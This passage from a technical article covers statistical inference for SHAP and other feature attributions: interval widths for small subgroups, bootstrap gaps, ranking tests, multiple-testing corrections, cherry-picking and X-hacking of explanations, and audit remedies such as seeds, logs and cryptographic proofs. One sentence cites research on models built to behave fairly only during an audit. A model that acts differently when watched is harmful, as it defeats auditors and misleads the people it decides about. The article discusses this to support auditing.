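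Intervals can also omit the uncertainty from selecting features. *φ-Table* fits a regression to the model's output using only the features that SHAP selected. It computes p-values as if that selection were fixed, so they don't account for the possibility that another sample would have led to different features.

### A group of 20 and a group of 980

Suppose the attributions for income have a standard deviation of 5 in each of two groups, one with 20 people and one with 980. The 95% interval for a group's average is

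$$\bar\phi \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation, $n$ is the number of people, and $t$ is 2.09 for 20 people and 1.96 for 980. The margins are ±2.3 for the small group and ±0.3 for the large one. The margin for the difference between the two averages is ±2.4, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small group, and explaining another thousand people in the large group would hardly reduce it. Noise in a shared reference sample matters less here. In a linear model, it shifts both groups' averages by the same amount and cancels in the difference.

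If the small group's true average is 2 points away from the overall average, a test at the 5% level will detect the difference in only about 40% of samples of 20 people. This probability is the test's *power*. Raising it to 80% would take a sample of 52 people.

When the test detects a difference, the estimate is usually too large. With 20 people, a difference has to be at least about 2.3 to be statistically significant. A true difference of 2 would therefore be estimated as about 3, on average, in the samples where the test detected it. An insignificant result also doesn't show that the groups are alike. If the observed difference is 2, the confidence interval runs from −0.4 to 4.4, so the true difference could be zero or twice the observed one.

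### What a bootstrap leaves out

Analysts often calculate intervals with a bootstrap, which draws many new samples of 20 people from the original 20, allowing repeats, and measures how much the average varies. With a standard deviation of 5, this typically gives a margin of ±2.1, slightly less than the correct ±2.3.

A more serious problem is that bootstrap samples contain only people from the original sample. Suppose 5% of the group have been bankrupt. The attribution for debt is −60 for them and averages 0 for everyone else, with a standard deviation of 5, so the true average for the group is −3. But 36% of samples of 20 people (0.95²⁰) include nobody who has been bankrupt. Bootstrap samples drawn from them don't either, and the interval extends about 2 points either side of an average close to 0. It will usually miss −3, and drawing more bootstrap samples won't fix this.

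An analyst can instead calculate how much a few unseen cases could change the SHAP values. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) does this for decision trees, where a prediction is the share of training cases with a given outcome in one of the tree's final subgroups. The method adds a few hypothetical cases with unknown outcomes and calculates the range of SHAP values that could result.

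For example, if 3 of 10 borrowers in a subgroup defaulted, the tree predicts a 30% risk. With two more borrowers, the prediction could range from 25% (3 of 12) to 42% (5 of 12). If 300 of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, two more could hardly change the prediction. The analyst chooses the number of hypothetical cases, so the range has no confidence level. The calculation also assumes that the structure of the tree stays the same.

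### Whether the leading feature really leads

Many readers care more about the order of the features than about their attribution values. In *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, Goldwasser and Hooker (2024) test whether the feature with the largest attribution for a single prediction really ranks first. Their experiments concern the error from approximating Shapley values, so the correct ranking is the one the software would reach with unlimited computing time.

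The test compares the leading feature with each of the others and verifies it only if it wins every comparison. More features do not increase the risk of a false verification, because a false leader would still have to beat the true one. The closest rival is usually the runner-up, and the test at the 5% level then requires

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1 - \hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_1^2 + \mathrm{SE}_2^2}} > 1.96$$

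where SE is the standard error of each attribution. If the attributions are 10 and 9 and both standard errors are 0.5, the ratio is 1.4, so the order remains unverified. Four times as many sampled feature sets would halve the standard errors and double the ratio to 2.8, which is enough if the estimates stay the same.

Goldwasser and Hooker applied the test to a neural network trained on the German Credit data, using 30 cases and 50 runs for each. In over a quarter of the cases, they could not verify the leading feature at the 5% level. The median number of verified ranks was one, and it rose to two when they accepted a 20% risk of error.

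They also developed software that keeps sampling feature sets until it can verify the top features. Repeating a test until it succeeds would produce too many false results, so whenever one version fails to separate two features, it discards their samples and draws new ones. This works because the software can easily draw new feature sets, whereas a bank with 20 applicants in a subgroup can't replace them with 20 new ones.

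Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, deal with the choice of people instead. They rank features by mean absolute attribution and calculate a range of possible ranks for each:

1. Compute the absolute attribution of every feature for every person.
2. For each pair of features, test whether their averages differ, using the differences within each person.
3. Correct the results for the number of pairs.
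4. Count how many features are significantly above and below each one.

If one of ten features is significantly above income and three are significantly below it, income's rank is between 2 and 7.

In the paper's example, a model predicts bicycle rentals, and the explained group is a sample of 50 rows. The order in which the month and working-day features rank depends on the sample. Across 1,000 such samples, one order appeared 69% of the time and the other 29%. With 1,000 rows per sample, the ranges were much narrower.

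A simpler approach would be to bootstrap the rows and record how each feature's rank varies. In simulations, the resulting ranges sometimes contained the true ranks less often than they should. Neuhof and Benjamini's ranges were wider than necessary, containing all the true ranks almost 100% of the time when the target was 90%. But even their method offers no guarantee when a few people have extremely large attributions, which is a particular risk in a small group.

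The same calculation can cover uncertainty about training if each row stands for a trained model instead of a person. Neuhof and Benjamini trained 10 models on samples of 3,000 defendants from the COMPAS data and found considerable uncertainty in the ranks. This measures how reliably training produces the same ranking, but a defendant facing a decision by one of those models may only want to know about that model.

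### Importance in a population

The importance measure of Williamson and Feng concerns the best possible prediction for a population, not one lender's model. They estimate it in four steps:

1. Draw feature sets at random, in proportion to their weights in the Shapley formula.
2. For each set, train a model on part of the data and measure its predictive success on the rest.
3. Fit importance scores to these results with a weighted regression, so that the scores add up to the improvement from using all features.
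4. Calculate the standard error from both the sampled people and the sampled feature sets.

With $n$ people and $\gamma n$ sampled sets, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{sets}}/\gamma}{n}}$$

Sampling more feature sets reduces only the variance that comes from sampling those sets. The uncertainty from sampling people remains, so Williamson and Feng conclude that it is enough to sample a number of sets proportional to the number of people.

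Testing whether a feature has any importance requires another method. True importance can't be negative, and when it is zero, the part of the variance formula that comes from sampling people is also zero. A test based on the usual standard error would then give too many false alarms. Williamson and Feng split the data in two. They estimate the feature's importance from one part and add the estimated predictive success of a model with no features. They estimate only the success of the model with no features from the other part. If the feature has no importance, the two results differ only by ordinary sampling noise, so a standard test works. However, splitting the data means that each estimate relies on fewer people.

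In simulated datasets of 500 to 4,000 people, the method's 95% intervals approached 95% coverage as the samples grew, but the test had little power for features only indirectly related to the outcome. The paper describes the intervals as quite wide for 4,000 intensive-care records with 37 features. A 2% subgroup would have 80 patients, and its intervals would be about seven times as wide as those for the full dataset if patients in the subgroup varied as much as patients overall.

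Goldwasser and Hooker's tests for single predictions are compatible with Williamson and Feng's doubts about inference for a single person, because they concern different quantities. A bank can calculate its model's attribution for one applicant as precisely as it likes, but it can't estimate from that one applicant how much income improves predictions for people with exactly the same features.

**Mean absolute SHAP values.** Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, developed confidence intervals for mean absolute and mean squared SHAP values, the averages that analysts most often report. They define the SHAP values using the true average outcome for people with given features instead of a fitted model. Software has to estimate that average outcome, and errors in the estimate affect the result.

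These errors inflate the mean absolute attribution most when the true attributions are near zero. If a feature's true attributions are all zero but the estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the mean absolute attribution is about 0.8. For attributions far from zero, positive and negative errors mostly cancel. An unimportant feature can therefore look more important in a group whose attributions are harder to estimate.

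Whitehouse and colleagues add two correction terms, one for errors in the estimated attributions and one for errors in the estimated outcomes. They then average over all pairs of people, with one person as the explained case and the other as the reference. This is sufficient for squared attributions. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so they replace $|\phi|$ with a smooth curve:

$$|\phi|\tanh(\beta|\phi|)$$

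With $\beta = 10$, an attribution of 0.5 hardly changes, but one of 0.05 becomes 0.023. A larger $\beta$ reduces this distortion but makes the curve bend more sharply at zero, which increases the effect of estimation errors there. The theory requires $\beta$ to increase with the number of people, but more slowly than the square root of that number.

The intervals are valid under several other assumptions:

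- The outcome has a limited range.
- Combining one person's features with another's gives combinations that can occur in the population and are not too rare. This fails if the data include 22-year-olds and people with 30-year credit histories.
- Many attributions may be exactly zero, but those just above or below zero must not be too concentrated.
- The estimates of outcomes and attributions improve fast enough as the sample grows.

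If a feature is irrelevant for everyone, the variance is zero and the usual normal approximation fails. Whitehouse and colleagues suggest setting a minimum for the estimated variance, which keeps the interval valid but can make it too wide. (Their formula takes the smaller of the estimate and the minimum, but the argument needs the larger.)

The theory describes what happens as samples grow and gives no minimum size, so it cannot justify an interval for 20 people. Restricting the data to a subgroup would also change the question, because both members of each pair would come from that subgroup. An analysis of women, for example, would compare women only with other women.

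**Treatment effects.** Morzywołek, Gilbert and Luedtke (2026), in *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity*, use Shapley values to study which features predict how much a patient benefits from a treatment. A feature's importance can differ from person to person, and they test whether it is zero for everyone. They smooth the estimated importance by averaging over people with similar features, then measure how far the whole smoothed curve is from zero. They use a bootstrap to estimate how large a distance could arise by chance.

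In simulations with 250 to 2,000 people, the test controlled false alarms but had low power in the smaller samples. An older method by Hines and colleagues, tested for comparison, did not adequately control false alarms at these sizes. A method that works in theory for very large samples can therefore be unreliable even with hundreds of people.

Morzywołek and colleagues also analyzed 597 previously infected people in a Covid-19 vaccine trial, of whom 305 received the vaccine and 292 a placebo. They tested six characteristics and found evidence that two, country and the initial level of antibodies against the BA.1 variant, predicted the vaccine's effect on later antibody levels. People who started with fewer antibodies benefited more.

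Researchers can restrict the test to a subgroup, such as the participants from one country. But the 597 participants came from seven countries, so each country had an average of 85, about a third of the smallest sample in the simulations.

### Two hundred tests

A bank that compares 20 features in each of 10 subgroups runs 200 tests. If no subgroup differs from the overall average, testing at a 5% significance level still produces 10 false alarms on average. Related features tend to produce false alarms together, so one audit may have none and another 30, but the average is still 10.

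The bank could avoid the problem by choosing one feature and one subgroup before looking at the results, then running a single test with all 20 people. If it wants to search across features and subgroups instead, it can correct for the number of tests in several ways.

**Bonferroni correction.** Dividing the 5% level by 200 gives a threshold of 0.025% for each test. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to at most 5%, however the tests are related. The margin grows from ±2.3 to ±5.0 for the group of 20, but only from ±0.3 to ±0.6 for the group of 980. In the group of 20, the chance of detecting a true difference of 3.3 falls from 80% with a single test to about 12%. Holm's procedure, one of the two corrections in Neuhof and Benjamini's work, gives the same guarantee with slightly more power.

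**False discovery control.** The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of findings that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × $k$/200, and counts the $k$ smallest as findings. With ten findings, the threshold is 0.25%, ten times the Bonferroni threshold, and the margin for 20 people is ±3.9. Morzywołek and colleagues used this procedure for their six characteristics.

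The 5% limit applies to the whole list. If large subgroups supply 40 real findings, the threshold rises to about 1% for the small groups too. This makes real differences in the small groups easier to find, but the few false findings on the list may all concern those groups. The guarantee also assumes that the tests are independent or positively related in a certain way, but attributions that have to add up to a fixed total can be negatively related.

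**Sample splitting.** The bank can search for differences in one half of the data and test what it finds in the other half. If the search produces one candidate, the test needs no correction, but it uses only 10 people from the small group, and the margin is ±3.6. With ten candidates and a Bonferroni correction, the margin is ±5.8, which is wider than when all 200 tests are run on all 20 people. For this group, splitting is better only if the search leaves at most four candidates, and a search based on 10 people could easily miss the real difference.

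**Partial pooling.** The bank can also pull each group's average towards the overall average, more strongly when the group is small. Let $\bar\phi_g$ be the group's average, $\bar\phi$ the overall average and $\tau$ the standard deviation of the true group averages. The pooled estimate is

$$\hat\mu_g = \bar\phi + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2/n_g}\,\bigl(\bar\phi_g - \bar\phi\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation within the group and $n_g$ its size. If $\tau$ is 1 and $\sigma$ is 5, a group of 20 keeps 44% of its observed difference and a group of 980 keeps 98%. An observed difference of 4 becomes 1.8 in the small group and 3.9 in the large one.

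| Method | Margin for 20 people | Main cost for the small group |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | ±2.3 | Many false alarms across 200 tests |
| Bonferroni | ±5.0 | Most real differences go unnoticed |
| False discovery control, ten findings | ±3.9 | No guarantee for each group separately |
| Sample splitting, one candidate | ±3.6 | Only half the people are left for the test |
| Partial pooling | ±1.5 | An unusual group looks more ordinary |

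The narrow margin for partial pooling depends on assuming that the groups resemble one another. If the true difference for the small group is 4 points, the pooled estimate will average only about 1.8. That makes pooling risky for an audit meant to find one badly treated minority, though it is useful for estimating many subgroup averages at once. With only ten groups, the bank would also have to guess $\tau$ or estimate it from very little data.

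### Checking a subgroup on new data

Chang and colleagues searched for unusual subgroups in 80% of each dataset and checked them on the remaining 20%, except for the school dataset, which was small and was split in half. In the other datasets, the subgroups' shares of the data changed by less than half a percentage point on average between the two parts. In the school dataset, they changed by about 2.5 points, which is a lot for a subgroup that should make up 1% to 5% of the pupils.

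The differences in average attributions were very similar in the two parts of the data for SHAP, LIME and gradients. Chang and colleagues conclude that searching through many groups had not inflated the differences. The check is convincing for the larger datasets, because a group of 3% has about 300 members in the test part of the census data and 180 in the test part of the bank data.

It is much weaker for the four pupils. Testing on new data removes the inflation that comes from searching for an extreme group, but the average of four people is still noisy. Its 95% interval extends 1.6 standard deviations of the attributions in each direction. The published table also lists only the largest disparity across all features and five ranges of group size. If Chang and colleagues picked that disparity by its value in the test data, some of the inflation will have returned.

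In artificial data for 4,000 people in which no group differed, the search found a largest disparity of 0.13, far smaller than in the data with a built-in difference. One artificial dataset gives only a rough idea of how large a disparity can arise by chance. To get a proper threshold, an analyst could shuffle the sensitive attributes among the people, leave the attributions in place, rerun the whole search and record the largest disparity, repeating this perhaps a thousand times. A disparity in the real data that exceeds 95% of the recorded values would be significant even after allowing for the search. The comparison should use groups of similar size, because small groups produce larger disparities by chance.

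Linear regression was less reliable. Chang and colleagues fitted a regression to each subgroup and compared its coefficients with those for the whole dataset. Some disparities were very different in the test data, and the researchers attribute this to unstable regressions in small subgroups.

This can happen with the COMPAS data. The test set has about 1,230 people, so a 4% subgroup has about 49, but the regression has 95 features. With fewer people than features, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well. Chang and colleagues added a small penalty that selects one of them, but the result can change a lot when a few people in the subgroup are replaced. (With partial membership, more than 49 people may contribute, some with little weight.) Averaging the attributions of 49 people is much easier, because it requires only one average per feature.

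### Whether a reference sample resembles its population

Someone who receives an explanation based on 100 reference rows may want to check that the rows resemble the lender's applicants. A common approach is to test whether the rows could be a random sample from that population. The test may have too little power to detect a difference, so a nonsignificant result does not establish that the sample is representative.

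Suppose 10% of applicants are self-employed, but a faulty procedure picks self-employed applicants only 5% of the time. In a sample of 100 rows, the test rejects at the 5% level only if four or fewer applicants are self-employed. This happens in only 44% of samples from the faulty procedure. With 1,000 rows, the test would detect the problem almost every time.

A small group can also be missing from the 100 rows without the test giving a significant result. Even with a one-sided test at the 5% level, a missing group has to make up at least about 3% of the population for its absence to be significant. If the analyst tests 20 features and applies a Bonferroni correction, this minimum rises to about 6%.

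Combinations of features are even harder to check. If 10% of applicants are over 65, 10% are self-employed and 1% are both, a reference sample can match the first two shares exactly and still contain nobody who is both. Separate tests of age and employment will not detect this gap. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are 190 pairs to test. After a Bonferroni correction, a combination missing from a sample of 100 would have to make up about 8% of the population for a test to detect its absence. Tests that compare whole distributions don't require listing the pairs, but they also have little power when there are many features and few rows.

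A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. In a sample of 100,000 rows, a share of 10.3% differs significantly from 10%. If the model deducts 50 points for the characteristic, the difference changes everyone's attribution by only 0.15 points. Anyone with access to the full reference data can skip the test and calculate how much the attributions change when the full data replace the sample.

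Without that access, the analyst can set a limit on the acceptable difference in advance and check whether the whole confidence interval falls within it. For a group that makes up 10% of applicants, a limit of 2 percentage points requires about 865 rows, even if the sample contains exactly the right share of that group. A sample of 100 rows has a margin of error of 6 points, so it could not pass this check.

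## Whether disclosure prevents selective reporting

An auditor who has the full reference data can recalculate an explanation with every row, and no longer has to test whether a sample of 100 resembles the population. This is one reason to make lenders disclose what goes into their explanations. Disclosure might achieve three things:

- Other people could reproduce the explanation.
- They could judge whether its reference suited the question.
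- They could be sure that the lender did not withhold a less welcome explanation.

Suppose the lender in the worked credit example publishes its scoring formula, the averages of all applicants and the resulting attributions of −4 for income, −10 for credit history and +5 for late payments. Anyone can then repeat the subtraction, or object that the averages include people the lender refused and are therefore a poor basis for explaining a refusal. But the published information would be the same if the lender had first compared the applicant with those who barely passed, got −5 for late payments and left that result out.

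*Selective reporting* means producing or considering several defensible explanations and disclosing only a preferred one. An analyst can do this in good faith, by trying several references and reporting only the first result that looks sensible. Each explanation is correct for its own reference, so checking the arithmetic of the published one cannot reveal that others were left out.

### What disclosure does achieve

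The first two benefits are worth having even without the third. If a lender compares women only with other women, the resulting attribution of zero for sex is meaningless. Unless the lender discloses that comparison, readers may take the zero as evidence that the model doesn't discriminate by sex.

Disclosure can also make the missing explanation matter less. With the scoring formula and the averages for applicants who barely passed, an outsider can calculate the −5 for late payments without knowing whether the lender ever calculated it. If every letter names its reference group, applicants or journalists who compare letters can see whether the lender changes the group from case to case.

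How much outsiders can check depends on what they receive. If they know the name of the reference group, they can question whether it is suitable, and with the group's averages they can recalculate a linear model's attributions. For most other models, they need the reference rows, which are other people's financial records, and some way to run the model on those rows.

### Twenty tries

Suppose an analyst has 20 ways to explain a model, and each has an independent 5% chance of giving a welcome result, such as leaving sex out of the top three features. The probability that at least one succeeds is

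$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

Suppose an analyst makes 20 attempts, each with a 5% chance of success. If the analyst publishes a successful one with its model, reference data, seed and code, every reader can reproduce it but can't tell from the publication that there were 19 others. A reader who knew about them would not be impressed, since 20 such attempts produce one success on average.

Real choices are seldom independent. Two reference groups that share most of their rows give similar attributions, so 20 such groups may amount to only a few separate tries. Random seeds come closer to independence because each one draws new background rows. In the earlier example, 28% of runs ranked income above credit history, so five runs would include at least one such ranking 81% of the time.

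The same calculation shows that selection can do no harm if a feature ranks first under every defensible reference and seed, because its chance of losing first place is then zero, even over 20 tries. Knowing how much the result varies is therefore at least as important to readers as knowing what the analyst did.

### A definition of cherry-picking

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, examine how much an outside auditor can find out about cherry-picking. They study counterfactual explanations, which tell a person what change would have reversed a decision, rather than attributions. In their opening example, a lender tells a refused woman that she would have been accepted if she had earned €10,000 more and worked two more years. This is true, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man,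 and the lender had said it preferred explanations with fewer changes.

Their definition starts from an explanation specification, the complete procedure for producing and choosing explanations. It contains a set of models $\mathcal{F}$, a set of explanation methods $\mathcal{A}$ and a criterion for ranking the results. Each random seed counts as a separate method. The possible explanations for a person $x$ are

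$$\mathcal{E}(x) = \{A_f(x) : f \in \mathcal{F},\ A \in \mathcal{A}\}$$

where $A_f(x)$ is the explanation that method $A$ gives for model $f$. The criterion puts them in order, with a fixed rule for ties, and an explanation is cherry-picked if it does not come first. In the example, changing the applicant's sex takes one change and the explanation she received takes two, so the lender cherry-picked.

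This definition doesn't depend on the lender's intentions, but it works only if the lender fixed the specification before seeing the results. In another of their examples, a woman with a temporary job has five possible explanations. The one with the fewest changes raises her income by €3,000 and changes her gender. Another raises her income by €1,000, gives her a permanent job and makes her a year older. This second explanation ranks third by number of changes, but first by distance once the features are on a common scale, narrowly ahead of the one that changes her gender (1.02 against 1.04). Both criteria are in common use, so a criterion that the lender names only after seeing the results proves little. Hinns and colleagues use *omittance* to mean leaving part of the real specification out of the stated one.

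### What an auditor can detect

Hinns and colleagues distinguish three levels of access:

| Access | What the auditor receives | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The stated models, methods and criterion, with code and seeds | Whether the explanation comes first under the stated specification |
| Partial | Some of these; the model may be private or a seed missing | Whether the explanation is plausible, given estimates of the missing parts |
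| Explanations only | The explanations | Very little |

Even with full access, an auditor can confirm that the stated procedure produces the reported explanation, but not that the provider tried no other procedures.

They tested this on US census data, with a random forest and a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. The imaginary provider avoided explanations that changed a person's sex, relationship or marital status, and didn't disclose this. When the stated criterion was distance, an auditor who reran the procedure for 10 people could detect the selection, because some reported explanations were further away than the best ones available.

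The result was different when the stated criterion was the number of changed features. The first 10 cases showed no discrepancies, and the first 100 showed eight. The number of changes takes only a few values, so ties are common, and an explanation that keeps sex unchanged often has as few changes as the best one.

If 8 in 100 cases have a discrepancy, an auditor who checks 10 random cases has a 43% chance of finding none. Checking 36 cases gives a 95% chance of finding at least one.

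Hinns and colleagues conclude that an auditor without the seeds cannot detect cherry-picking from the usual quality scores. They varied the seeds of the model and of the search, 50 of each, and averaged the results over 500 people. Selected explanations did not always look worse than ordinary ones; in 25 of 100 comparisons with matching seeds, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted ones. Changing the seed often made more difference than the selection did.

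The results of the 25 comparisons partly depend on the software, which stops at the first counterfactual it finds. Restricting the search can reduce the number of changes in that counterfactual by steering the software away from pointless ones. This could not happen if the software examined every possibility, so the scores would then be more informative.

Hinns and colleagues prove that selective reporting cannot be detected from the explanations alone if there are no limits on the possible models and explanation methods. Knowing the type of model can help. For example, suppose a lender claims to use a linear model, but its explanations imply that a higher income helps women and hurts men. A linear model without an interaction term between income and gender could not have produced those explanations.

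### What carries over to attributions

The central argument applies in full here because it doesn't depend on the type of explanation. Rerunning a stated procedure shows what it produces, but not what else the provider ran. The calculation about audit sizes also applies, but the rates of 8 in 100 and 25 in 100 do not, because they come from one dataset and one search program.

The definition needs some adjustment for attributions. People who use counterfactuals can at least agree that a smaller change is better, even if they measure size differently, but attributions have no comparable score. Deletion tests don't provide one, because their rankings depend on the values that replace the deleted features, as Picard and colleagues showed.

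Once a provider has fixed the model, the features, the reference and the method for filling in unknown features, only one list of Shapley values is correct. An auditor with full access can calculate that list and compare it with the provider's. Auditing counterfactuals is harder, because the auditor has to rule out a better explanation that the search may have missed.

The provider's freedom is then almost entirely in choosing the specification, especially the reference. Selective reporting of attributions is therefore mostly omittance, which Hinns and colleagues found an auditor cannot rule out even with full access. They recommend reproducible procedures, shared standards and limits on the provider's choices rather than relying on detection afterwards. That advice applies at least as strongly to attributions.

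### X-hacking

An analyst can also select earlier, when choosing the model. *X-Hacking* (Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) describes searching among models of similar accuracy for one whose SHAP values support a conclusion chosen in advance. Each model would be defensible on its own, but the analyst deceives readers by leaving out the others. This is similar to p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses and report only those with a statistically significant result.

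One study examined 23 public datasets. For each, it trained a standard random forest, noted the most important feature, and then spent an hour searching for more accurate models with automatic model selection. In about a third of the datasets, that feature stayed in the top three in every more accurate model. In a similar share, it fell out of the top three in almost all of them. In data on heart disease, several of the more accurate models reversed the apparent effect of a person's height. The attributions used only 50 background rows, so sampling noise may explain some of the changes in rank.

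Whether a feature's importance can change this much depends on the other features. In simulations, importance moved easily between two features that carried the same information, with no loss of accuracy. Shifting it became harder as noise made the two features less alike. Sharma and colleagues conclude that such shifts are impossible when all the features are independent. Auditors should therefore look most closely at features that others can replace.

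How misleading it is to report only one model's attributions depends on the claim. If a medical researcher uses one model's SHAP values to argue that being tall protects against heart disease, readers need to know that being tall raises the predicted risk in equally accurate models. But when a lender explains its own decisions, the attributions correctly describe the model it used, even if it rejected ten others. That model may still rely on stand-ins for a sensitive feature, which is a reason to examine the model as well as its explanations.

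Sharma and colleagues have no evidence that anyone has done this in practice. They propose three safeguards:

- **Explanation histograms.** A reviewer with the raw data trains many plausible models and plots how a feature's attribution varies among them. A reported value far out in the tail is suspicious.
- **Pipeline analysis.** A reviewer compares the code with the published description and with normal practice in the field. Software could help by comparing diagrams of the processing steps, but extracting these correctly is difficult.
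- **Registered plans.** Analysts publish their plan in advance, in enough detail to cover the models and settings that automatic software would search.

An extreme result in the histogram is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove selective reporting. An honest analyst's result will fall among the most extreme 5% one time in 20, and the reviewer's collection of models may not be typical of what analysts would build. A result near the middle may also have been selected, but in that case the selection did little harm.

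A provider can also report selectively by choosing a reference sample that looks representative but understates the importance of a sensitive feature. Sharma and colleagues mention biased sampling of the data used to compute SHAP values as a known way to deceive fairness checks.

### A reporting checklist

In their survey of July 2026, Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. The items cover:

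1. the model and the output to be explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any processing before display
3. the reference
4. the value function
5. the path or sampling design
6. the mathematical conditions that the method satisfies
7. approximation error, seeds and uncertainty
8. checks that the attributions respond to changes in the model or data
9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
10. known weaknesses in the setting

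The checklist is presented as a proposal, not an agreed standard. If researchers used it, readers would know which question an attribution answers. Researchers would have to reveal little, because they would only need to describe the reference group, not publish its rows.

Even a completed checklist can leave gaps. One of Sarpong and Commey's own examples is a credit-risk model with 1,000 reference rows from the training data. For item 7, they report that the computation is exact, with no sampling error. This is true for those 1,000 rows, but if the rows are a random draw from a larger dataset, another draw would give different attributions. The example includes neither a seed nor a list of the rows.

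None of the checklist's items covers how many other specifications the analyst tried. Sarpong and Commey consider dependence on the baseline a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present the result as the one true answer. By that standard, a lender that tried 20 references, reported only the most flattering result, and named the reference behind it would have done nothing wrong. The checklist works well for reproducing results and judging suitability, but it does not address withheld results.

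### Fixing the reference in advance

A lender could register its reference group before any applications arrive. This would prevent it from choosing a group for each applicant after seeing the result, and two people with identical applications would get the same reasons.

But a lender can register a reference early and still know what effect it will have. If the model is linear and the lender has tried two references on last year's applicants, it knows exactly how the choice between them will affect this year's letters. Registration stops the lender from tailoring a reference to this year's applicants, but not from choosing one that suits it in general.

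This advantage disappears if a regulator chooses the reference, but the rule has to be precise. One of the two groups Regulation B allows is applicants "at or slightly above" the passing score, which leaves room to decide what counts as "slightly". The regulator would also have to specify how lenders update the group. The example of Woźnica and colleagues showed that an attribution can change sign when more customers start to repay, so a lender that could choose when to refresh its data would still have some influence.

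A single prescribed reference also can't suit every question, but the regulator could prescribe one for the letters and let lenders use others internally.

Disclosure can involve little loss of privacy. A lender can register a digital fingerprint of its reference rows, a short code that would change if anyone altered a single value. The rows remain secret until an auditor asks for them, and the auditor can then confirm that they match the fingerprint.

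### Seeds and logs

If an auditor draws the random seed after the lender has fixed everything else, the lender can't try several seeds and keep the one that gives the best result. This doesn't reduce privacy. Hinns and colleagues suggest similar rules, such as declaring a set of seeds beforehand or averaging over several.

Having an auditor choose the random seed removes the lender's influence over which background rows are drawn, but the attributions still vary from seed to seed. The German Credit applicant with a 94% predicted risk, for example, would still get reasons that depend on the draw. Using every reference row is better where computing time allows, because it avoids the draw entirely. Neither measure affects the choice of reference group, which can matter more than the seed.

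A complete log of all runs would answer the third question directly, since it would contain the explanations that the lender decided not to use. But it is hard to know whether a log is complete. If the lender keeps the log itself, others have to take its word for that, and the log does not cover runs on a different computer. A log is more reliable if the model runs only on a server that records every request. Even then, the lender's staff may have learned from an earlier version of the model what to expect.

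Logs are also the most intrusive remedy for the lender. Each entry may contain an applicant's data, and together the entries show how the lender develops its models. Analysts who know that an auditor will read every run may stop running tests that could uncover a problem. A lender could instead report only the number of specifications it tried. That would reveal much less and still let a reader roughly repeat the 20-tries calculation, though the reader would have to trust the number.

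### Several references, or the model itself

A lender could also publish attributions for several references. If it used both groups that Regulation B allows, the applicant in the worked example would see that income and credit history count against the application either way, but that whether late payments count for or against it depends on the reference group. With both results published together, the lender could no longer present either as the only answer, and it would have less to gain from selecting references. This wouldn't require a log of the lender's past runs.

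The lender still chooses which references to show, and could pick several that agree. Disclosure therefore works best when a regulator chooses the references. It also makes explanations longer. An applicant may not want two sets of reasons that partly contradict each other, so the full results may be more useful to an auditor than to the applicant. Disclosure adds little privacy risk if the lender publishes only the attributions and a description of each group.

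Access to the model allows further checks. The auditor can calculate explanations that the lender never considered, or change the recorded sex and see what happens to the score. SHAP can work from a model's outputs alone, so the lender can let the auditor submit inputs without handing over the model's weights. The auditor also needs reference rows, which the lender may have to provide in a secure setting to protect the people they describe. Someone who can submit enough inputs may be able to build a close copy of the model, so lenders have a reason to limit the number of inputs or demand confidentiality.

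The auditor must also make sure that the model being examined is the one that makes the decisions. Sharma and colleagues mention research on models designed to behave fairly only during an audit, which they compare to cars rigged to pass emissions tests. Comparing the model's outputs with past decisions catches simple substitutions, but it's hard to be certain without some way to tie the lender to a single model.

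An auditor with access to the model can therefore ask how much the explanation can vary, rather than what the lender withheld, and can answer without relying on the lender's account. Access doesn't show whether the lender reported selectively on purpose. A court deciding on a penalty may care about that, but an applicant who wants to know what counted against the application usually won't.

### Cryptographic proof

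Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, offer a way to tie a lender to one model without revealing it. They combine two cryptographic tools. A *commitment* works like a sealed envelope: the lender can't change the contents later, and nobody else can read them. A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The procedure has four steps:

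1. The lender publishes a commitment to the model's weights. The settings of the explanation method are either public or part of the commitment.
2. A customer submits an application together with a random number.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that both come from the committed model.
4. The customer's software checks the proof.

The explanation method is LIME, which needs randomly altered copies of the input. The lender commits to a random number in advance, the other side provides a second one, and the software generates the copies from their sum. Neither side can control the result alone, so this has the same effect as a seed drawn by an auditor.

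Proving every step of a calculation is slow, so Yadav and colleagues look for shortcuts. For example, LIME has to find the linear model that best fits the outputs. The proof only shows that the lender's solution is very close to the best possible one, which takes much less work than repeating the search.

The system was tested on three datasets about income and credit. For small neural networks with two layers of 16 units, creating a proof took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took at most 0.12 seconds. Rounding the weights to four decimal places, which the cryptographic software requires, lowered accuracy by about 1%. A variant that explains the nearest point on the decision boundary took nearly five minutes to prove.

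A valid proof rules out using one model for decisions and another for explanations, giving different customers different models, or changing the explanation after calculating it. Little secrecy is lost, because the proof makes the model's type and size public but not its weights.

Yadav and colleagues point out that the system can't detect a lender that trained its model to give innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. Detecting this would also require a proof about the training. The explanation may also be poor, since the proof shows only that the lender followed the procedure.

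They did not test SHAP, which would raise two further problems. First, proofs could take much longer. Their tests used 300 altered copies for each explanation, but SHAP with 100 background rows and 1,024 sets of features needs about 100,000 model outputs. Second, a lender could commit to its reference rows and prove that it used them for everyone, but the proof would not show that the rows were real applicants, that they suited the question or that the lender had tried no others before committing. The lender could therefore still choose its reference selectively.

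### What European law requires

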